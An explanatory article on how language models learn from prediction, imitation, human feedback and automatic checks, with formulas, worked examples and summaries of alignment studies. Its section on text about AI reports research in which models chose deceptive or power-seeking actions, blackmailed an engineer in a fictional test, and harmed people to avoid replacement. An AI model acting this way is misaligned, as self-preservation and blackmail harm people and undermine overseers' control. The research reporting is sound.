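# What teaches an AI system: human feedback, imitation, self-supervised learning and evolution compared

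## What signals can teach a machine?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs which improve at a task by adjusting themselves, instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. The learning signal determines each adjustment. It can be the next word of a document, a demonstration to copy, a grade from a person, the result of an automatic test, or survival among competing variants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from several of these in turn. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF. Whether a language model needs human feedback to be useful depends on what it can learn from the other signals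 alone.

The comparison goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* how to program a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate, writing the program by hand would take sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. He then considered what shapes an adult mind and named three components: its initial state, say at birth; its education; and experience other than education. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

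Turing did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the machine as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

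The signals still fit the three components fairly well. Selection shapes the initial state: evolution kept some genomes and discarded others, much as engineers do with designs. Education covers whatever a teacher prepares for the pupil. In imitation, the teacher provides behaviour to copy. With grades, the pupil acts and the teacher scores the result. An automatic check leaves the scoring to a program, which compares an answer with a key or runs software against its tests. Other experience consists of predicting data that nobody prepared as a lesson, and acting in an environment and seeing what happens, without a grade.

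Learning to predict text falls somewhere between Turing's categories of education and other experience. Hardly any of the writing that language models learn from was meant to teach machines, but a good deal of it is teaching material, and engineers select it carefully. Labs gather and filter ten to twenty times more data than they end up using, according to Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

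### Two update rules

Most training of language models comes down to two rules for changing a model's numbers.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, then the probability of token $y_t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Here the policy is the model and the actions are tokens. The parameters $\theta$ are the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model.

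Prediction and imitation both lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Each training step changes $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, $y$ is a stretch of some document and there is no separate prompt. In imitation, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for language models, $x$ is a request and $y$ is an answer worth copying. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states explicitly that both use the same loss. For fine-tuning, engineers change the data, leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions, and take smaller steps. In OLMo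 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak step size in fine-tuning was a thirtieth of that in pretraining, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Reinforcement learning follows a different gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

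$R(y)$ is the score of the whole response, and $J(\theta)$ is the model's average score. $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in which to move the parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and its subscript shows that the average is over responses the model itself writes. Nobody can compute that average over every possible response, so engineers average over a sample of rollouts, which are complete attempts from prompt to final answer.

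The formula takes a few steps to derive. The average score is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$, a sum over all possible responses in which only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$ is the average of $R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities, which gives the sum over $t$. The derivation doesn't require differentiating $R$, so the score can come from anything that returns a number, such as an annotator, a reward model (a second model that predicts what annotators would say), an answer key or a test suite.

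*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two gradients in the same notation, and both contain the factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. In copying, someone else wrote $y$ and the factor is always multiplied by 1, while in reinforcement the model generated $y$ and the factor is multiplied by the score. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from that score, such as the average score of other attempts at the same prompt, so that better-than-usual responses become more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

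Turing wrote that a reward signal should make a machine more likely to repeat the events that led up to it, and a punishment signal less likely. He had tried this with his "P-type" machine, which Diane Proudfoot describes in *Child machines*. The machine began with an incomplete program. A "pain" input cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" input made them permanent. The machine learned so slowly that Turing called the results disappointing, and he concluded that rewards could be at best a part of teaching because they carry so little information.

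### One sentence as a target and as an attempt

Suppose a half-trained model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and each word in the answer "It is Paris" is one token. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "is" 0.8 after that, and "Paris" only 0.25, because it gives "Lyon" 0.6. The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

Suppose a person wrote the sentence for the model to copy. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for "It", 0.22 for "is" and 1.39 for "Paris", for a total of 2.30. The correction is also largest at the last word. A model computes a raw score for every candidate token before it produces probabilities. The update raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability: 0.5 for "It", 0.2 for "is" and 0.75 for "Paris". It lowers each rival's score in proportion to the rival's own probability, which is 0.6 for "Lyon".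 A single demonstration is enough to locate the mistake and supply the right word. The update on those three words would have been the same if the exchange had appeared on a web page during pretraining.

Without the demonstration, the model answers for itself, and a grader gives 1 for exactly "It is Paris" and 0 for anything else. About nine attempts in ten score 0. With $R = 0$ the model doesn't change, even after the roughly one attempt in four that produces "It is Lyon". When the model does write "It is Paris", about one time in ten, the update is identical to the copying update, token for token. With a baseline equal to the average score of 0.1, failures also change the model, because each failure gets a multiplier of −0.1 and each success gets 0.9. But the multiplier applies to the whole sentence, so an update after "It is Lyon" lowers the probability of "It is" along with "Lyon", even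 though "It is" was correct. Such errors average out only over many attempts.

Averaged over all attempts, the graded update without a baseline is 0.1 times the copying update, so multiplying it by 10 makes the two equal. *GFT* (2026) derives the general result that imitation is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and with each attempt weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

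This is mathematically exact, but learning from grades can take far more attempts, because the model has to find the sentence itself instead of being shown it. If the model gave "It is Paris" a one-in-a-million chance, a single demonstration would still produce a full-sized update, while grading would take a million attempts, on average, to find an answer to reward. Grades have the advantage that they can reward several good answers, though an exact-match grader doesn't use it. A sensible grader would also accept "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", whereas copying makes those answers less likely as it makes the demonstrated one more likely.

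Two of the signals, selection and ungraded experience, fit the rules more loosely. Selection needs no gradient. An engineer (or nature) produces variants, selects survivors by some criterion, and makes altered copies of them. Learning from ungraded experience often uses the prediction loss on data produced by the learner's own actions, such as camera images taken after a robot arm moves.

### From three steps to many

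A language model first learns to predict text, usually from 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplies "George W. Bush" and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, internet gambling laws and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. People in the field call all training after pretraining "post-training".

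In 2022 the standard post-training recipe, which OpenAI had set out for its InstructGPT model, had three steps that all drew their signal from human judgement. Engineers first trained the base model to imitate answers written mostly by people. They then collected human comparisons between pairs of model answers and trained a reward model on them. Finally, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to grade its answers.

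*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how later developers extended this recipe and then restructured it. In 2023, Llama 2 used several rounds of human feedback, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In 2024, Llama 3 went through six rounds of training without reinforcement learning. Its reward model only filtered answers, which the next version then copied or learned to prefer. Late that year, Tülu 3 added a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale RLVR the main stage of training, with imitation used to prepare the model for it and refine the result afterwards.

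By 2026 many developers were training separate models for mathematics, coding and web search, then training a single student model to match all of them, a step known as multi-teacher distillation. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was the first to describe this approach clearly. Lambert and Timbers list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among the 2026 models that do not use it.

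The table shows where each recipe's signals came from, with Lambert's figures for the first three models and Xiaomi's own for the last.

| Model | Answers to copy | Preference judgements | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 10,000, mostly from people | human comparisons on 33,000 prompts | none |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million, mostly from other models | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
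| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | over 100,000, later about 800,000, largely from its own earlier versions | reward models in the last stage | reasoning problems, until scores levelled off |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | millions, from Xiaomi's own specialised models | a judge model with written rubrics | about 120,000 coding tasks and 150,000 search tasks, among others |

Within four years, nearly every part of the 2022 recipe had become less central. In the conversation that accompanied the survey, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that developers now use little human demonstration data, as far as anyone can tell from public documents. He guessed that synthetic preference data matters much more than human preference data, and said that reward models are still used, but not as the main target of reinforcement learning.

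NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and, by Timbers's account, gained a great deal from it, so the changes in other recipes don't prove that the human pieces were never needed. He suspected that some of those changes follow fashion more than a full set of ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient at a time and measure how much performance drops. Developers may drop a stage because it does nothing, because something cheaper does the same job, or because they are copying DeepSeek.

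The leading closed labs mostly don't disclose how they train their models. In the model report on its transparency hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5.5 had "substantial post-training" after pretraining, and lists user data and synthetic data from other models among its sources. The report doesn't break the post-training into stages or give any proportions.

Developers have also shifted computing toward reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown since.

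### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who argue over whether human feedback is necessary are often arguing about different things. A signal can create an ability, make an existing ability appear on request, or steer what the ability is used for, and each of these effects requires a different test.

A signal is necessary to create an ability if, without it, the model cannot do the task no matter how it is prompted or how many attempts it gets. A single failure on a plain question is not enough to show this. The Llama base model had already learned the right president, George W. Bush, through prediction rather than human grades, but it lacked the habit of answering and then stopping.

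That habit is about making an ability appear on request. Here a signal is necessary if the model has the competence without it but an ordinary user, typing an ordinary question, would not get the benefit. Researchers disagree about how much of post-training is of this kind. Lambert has long defended an "elicitation" view, on which the base model holds most of the potential and post-training draws it out. His favourite evidence is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. This doesn't settle the question, because a benchmark average rises in the same way whether training uncovered a skill or built one. Lambert now thinks the view probably holds only for lighter recipes, and not for models that receive reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash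 Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning as activating "latent capabilities" from pretraining, and reinforcement learning as pushing capabilities beyond what fine-tuning alone can achieve.

Steering concerns a model that is already able and responsive. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress first, then suggests one quick run-through and tells the user it's fine to rest. Any model that can write one can write the other, and there is no answer key for deciding which is better. The same is true of more serious choices, such as whether a model that knows chemistry should explain a synthesis to a stranger. A signal is necessary for steering if, without it, the model uses its abilities in ways people don't want.

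The case for human involvement seems strongest for steering, because steering depends on what people want. People can express this through grades, but they can also write demonstrations or principles for another model to apply. Anthropic says its post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution.

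## What does a model learn from predicting text, before anyone grades it?

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a document, and the document supplies the correct answer. This is called self-supervised learning because nobody has to label or grade anything. Each token adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A model can lower its loss for quite a while by learning common words, grammar and which words tend to appear together. After that, predicting the tokens it still gets wrong mostly requires knowing a fact or working something out.

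### Two tokens that take some work

A stockroom report might contain the line "We received 17 boxes of 24 pencils, which makes 408 pencils." If "408" is a single token, a model that predicts only that a three-digit number comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 of them, has a loss of $\ln 900 = 6.80$ on that token. If it also gets the last digit from 7 × 4 = 28, 90 candidates remain and the loss falls to 4.50. If it also estimates that the product lies between 350 and 449, ten candidates remain and the loss is 2.30, but it has to multiply to get the loss close to zero.

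Memorising answers helps a model predict only the sums it has seen. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and most of those sums rarely or never appear in writing. A general method for addition lowers the loss on unseen sums too.

In the other example, a story, Maya puts her passport in the desk and goes to work. While she is out, her brother moves it to the wardrobe. The story breaks off at "Maya comes home and, to get her passport, opens the". The next word is "desk", although the passport is in the wardrobe. If her brother texts her about the move, the next word is "wardrobe".

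Suppose the two versions are equally common. A model that always gives 0.9 to the place named first and 0.1 to the other has an average loss of 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by splitting the probability evenly. To bring the loss down to 0.11 on both versions, the model has to base its prediction on what Maya has been told. The loss depends only on whether the prediction changes when her information does, so a low loss doesn't settle whether the model represents her beliefs in any deeper sense.

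A low loss on these tokens requires the skill, but training may not produce it. Each step lowers the loss over a large batch of text in which such tokens are rare, and a small model may use up its parameters on more common patterns. Having more parameters helps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributes the larger model's big lead on knowledge tests to its additional parameters, which retain more from pretraining.

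### What base models can do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured what GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, had learned from prediction alone. They left the parameters fixed and varied only the prompt. In the zero-shot condition, the model got only an instruction. In the few-shot condition, it also got solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and had to continue the pattern.

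On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was a record for models answering without looking anything up, including models fine-tuned for the task. Solved examples of other trivia questions don't contain the answer to the next one, so the extra seven points probably reflect knowledge GPT-3 already had but didn't use when given the question alone. The case is less clear for tasks such as unscrambling words or using a newly defined word in a sentence. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns such a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

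GPT-3 was trained much like GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, but mostly on a larger scale. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples in its prompt. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including ANLI, which measures how well a model can judge whether one statement follows from another.

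Base models much smaller than GPT-3 can now do a good deal more. *No Second Run* (2026) describes one with about 30 billion parameters, roughly a sixth as many as GPT-3. It scores 92.8% on GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), 78.8% on HumanEval (short programs that must pass tests) and 68.4% on MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions from many academic fields). The base version of DeepSeek's larger V4 model has similar maths and coding scores, according to its Hugging Face model card, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It also scores 64.5% on MATH (competition problems) and 85.6% on TriviaQA.

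Recent base models have usually been trained on more than raw web text, though. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that its data often include code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. Some of the progress since GPT-3 may therefore come from predicting text that closely resembles demonstrations, still without anyone grading what the model writes.

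### What they don't do when asked

If a user types "What is the capital of France?" into a base model, it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" On the web, a question like that often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question. The prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

A request on its own doesn't establish what kind of document it belongs to. Brown and colleagues note that even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may be unsure what to include. Solved examples remove much of this doubt, and a carefully written prompt can get a base model to behave much like an assistant.

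Better prediction won't fix a second kind of failure. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model given poor code is likely to continue with more poor code, even if the user wants good code. Sloppy programmers tend to stay sloppy, so a model that detects sloppy code and continues in the same style gets a lower loss than one that writes better code. The same goes for falsehoods and insults, which people also write. The model may well be able to do better in these cases, but the prediction loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

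### Where base models win

Post-training fixes much of this, but it can make models worse at other things. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used tasks that all reward unpredictability to compare the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three were stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: after imitation only, after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

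In the simplest task, each model picked a random whole number from 0 to 10, 1,500 times. The base models favored 7 slightly, while the post-trained models favored it heavily, and Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times farther from an even spread than the base models', or more.

Asking for ten numbers at once gave a more mixed result. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four post-trained versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries, yet sequences without repeats were the most common kind for every post-trained model. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random ones do.

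West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see each model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even in the first game and win about 86% of rounds in the second. The 70-billion-parameter models did as follows.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
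|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tülu, imitation only | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu, with preference pairs | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Imitation alone accounts for part of the damage, so grades can't take all the blame. Preference training seems to add to it.

In the small poetry test, the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. People made 720 comparisons between random pairs, choosing the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred on one and the most pleasant on none. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If that pattern holds more widely, training on what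 people prefer would push a model toward pleasant poems, even though the same people can recognise originality when asked.

Being predictable is a more serious problem in bargaining and fiction than in rock-paper-scissors, where losing matters little, or in picking random numbers, which any programming language can do. The tests used plain instructions, so they don't show whether post-training removed the ability to be unpredictable or only made it harder to bring out.

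### Steering by choosing and marking text

Nobody grades a model's output in pretraining, but human judgement has already shaped the data. People wrote most of the text, and developers decide which of it to keep. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes domain experts helping to define detailed criteria for data quality, and filters that remove text generated by weaker models. Text from chatbots can also bring in human grades indirectly. If people's preferences shaped a chatbot's style and its answers end up on the web, the next base model learns to predict that style.

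Developers can use the same route on purpose. Korbak and colleagues scored every sentence of a training set with a classifier that detects toxic comments, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They then trained the model with the ordinary prediction loss, so it learned $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$, the probability of a sentence $x$ given its marker $c$. To use the model, one supplies the "good" marker and lets it continue. The model has still learned from the bad sentences, but it associates them with the "bad" marker.

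Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The method also worked for keeping personal information out of text and for making Python code follow a style guide. Discarding bad documents was effective too, but the markers gave the best overall trade-off between cleaner output and general ability. The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters.

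Human judgement enters here through the classifier, which learned from comments that people labelled. The timing of the markers also matters. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), found that in tests with hostile prompts, using the markers throughout pretraining always beat adding them for only the last 330 million tokens, about a tenth of the total, and usually beat adding them for the last half.

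In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went further and rewrote the harmful text, working with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They instructed a GPT-4 model to score sample web pages for harm, then used classifiers to score the whole training set. Their main test measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after safety fine-tuning, followed by a little more fine-tuning on school maths.

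With raw web text the rate was 38.8%. Keeping only the safest pages made it worse, at 43.8%, probably because the model had never met harmful material and hadn't learned how to respond to it. The next steps each added something:

- Rewriting moderately harmful pages as explanations, such as a parent telling a child about lynching, brought the rate to 33.6%.
- Dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%.
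- Articles explaining why such requests are harmful brought it to 20.0%.
- A marker scattered through the harmful text that remained brought it to 8.4%. When the model writes, a search procedure drops the continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

Just after safety fine-tuning, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Further, harmless training on maths then nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's compliance rate but barely changed that of the safety-pretrained model. This suggests that later training can hide a tendency from pretraining without removing it.

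Maini and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) confirms that safety from pretraining largely survives later fine-tuning, but finds the resulting models less useful than ones that got their safety in post-training. It also describes building safety into pretraining for every new model as prohibitively expensive.

### Text about AI

A base model prompted to continue as an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and much of what people have written about AI is science fiction or warnings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. Each model answered thousands of questions that offered an AI two actions, one of them misaligned,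 meaning deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise against what its developers intend.

The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the data, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. The documents about well-behaved AIs worked equally well on questions they had not been written around, cutting the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AIs had no effect on such questions.

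The benefit persisted after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that picking one of two options is very different from acting in the world.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on the good documents, one on the bad and one on neither, then gave all three reasoning training with automatic checks and no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three still ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic chats and agent tasks, the copies trained on good and bad documents showed no consistent difference. Oddly, both did as well as or better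 than the third copy in the chat tests. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AIs in the documents behave well.

Anthropic had more success with documents about its own model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. It concluded that safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, had not fully covered work as an agent, so in that setting the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of AIs. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning. Part of the difference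 from OpenAI's results may be that Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted this particular model to have, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs in general.

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same taste in cheese, citing affordability for one copy and American values for the other. Both copies then imitated the same chats about cheese. Afterwards the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. In another test, an agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Documents and fine-tuning together cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither method alone came close to those rates.

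A small change in later training can largely undo this. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign ships to trade routes, either by a charter of rules or for maximum profit. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both policies gave the same answer. The model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the policies differed. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model trained on the changed examples still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

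The documents also had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. In one model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with imitation but only 8 points with reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

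## How far does copying demonstrations go?

If most of an assistant's competence is already in the base model, a small set of good answers to copy might be enough to bring it out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

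### A thousand examples, or three

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

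Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won most of its comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

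A much smaller test may be the best evidence for the hypothesis. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when people tried to hold one. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are very little to learn conversation from, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

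LIMA was less reliable with harmful requests. Its training data included 13 of them. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Human judgement also shaped the data, although the training loss contained no grades. For the 400 Stack Exchange examples, two-fifths of the training set, the researchers took the top answer to each question, and only if users' votes had given it a score of at least 10.

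In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) did not change the model's parameters. They first measured what post-training changes. A post-trained model, such as Llama-2-chat, answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the answer's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the answer went on.

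This comparison makes the change look smaller than it is, because the base model always continues an answer that the post-trained model began. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the "sorry" that turns the answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL to supply those missing cues. It contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded safety. The table gives the average scores.

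| Base model | Plain question template | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (imitation) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did slightly better than post-training. But the researchers had modelled its three sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they suspected that this style, with its many lists, came from reward models trained on human feedback. They also adopted the general instructions from Llama-2-chat. URIAL shows that three examples can convey a style people like once someone has worked out what it is, but leaves open whether anyone would have found that style without asking people.

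### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

Both studies relied on a judge's impression of the answers, which can miss errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

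The researchers then ran tests with known answers, covering academic subjects, factual questions and programming. The imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. More imitation data of the same kind didn't help, but a larger base model did. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, the best imitator used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong.

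The prediction loss probably explains this. A student that lacks the facts can still lower its loss by matching the opening, layout and confident tone, and a broad set of conversations contains little about any particular fact. Narrow imitation worked much better. Imitators trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers in the style of one factual test came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

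These results fit the hypothesis that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge. They also weaken LIMA's evidence, since crowd workers' preferences can't establish that two models are equally able. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the shallow part of what post-training adds and give only that part to a base model. This made the model safe and removed toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully post-trained one on grade-school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

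Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". Critics, including Lambert, had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more post-training than the hypothesis seems to allow. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity:

$$C(\text{task}, \delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

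This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score $\delta$ on a task when it can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, examples to train on or changes to the parameters, and all of these count towards its length. LIMA and URIAL are then two ways of looking for a short program. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches $\delta$ sets an upper limit on it.

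With base models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, could be enough for strong results on some tasks. Getting the best performance out of a base model usually took megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. So on these tasks, post-training made it much easier to reach an ability that pretraining had already put within reach. But a program as long as a gigabyte is hard to describe as only a change of tone. Program length also leaves out the data and computing needed to find the program, which can be large even when the program is short.

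Large-scale imitation can also produce results that style alone cannot explain. In *On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 400,000 prompts with worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. It then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems with numerical answers. But each further gain requires more data, and the researchers estimated that copying alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

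### Why small mistakes add up

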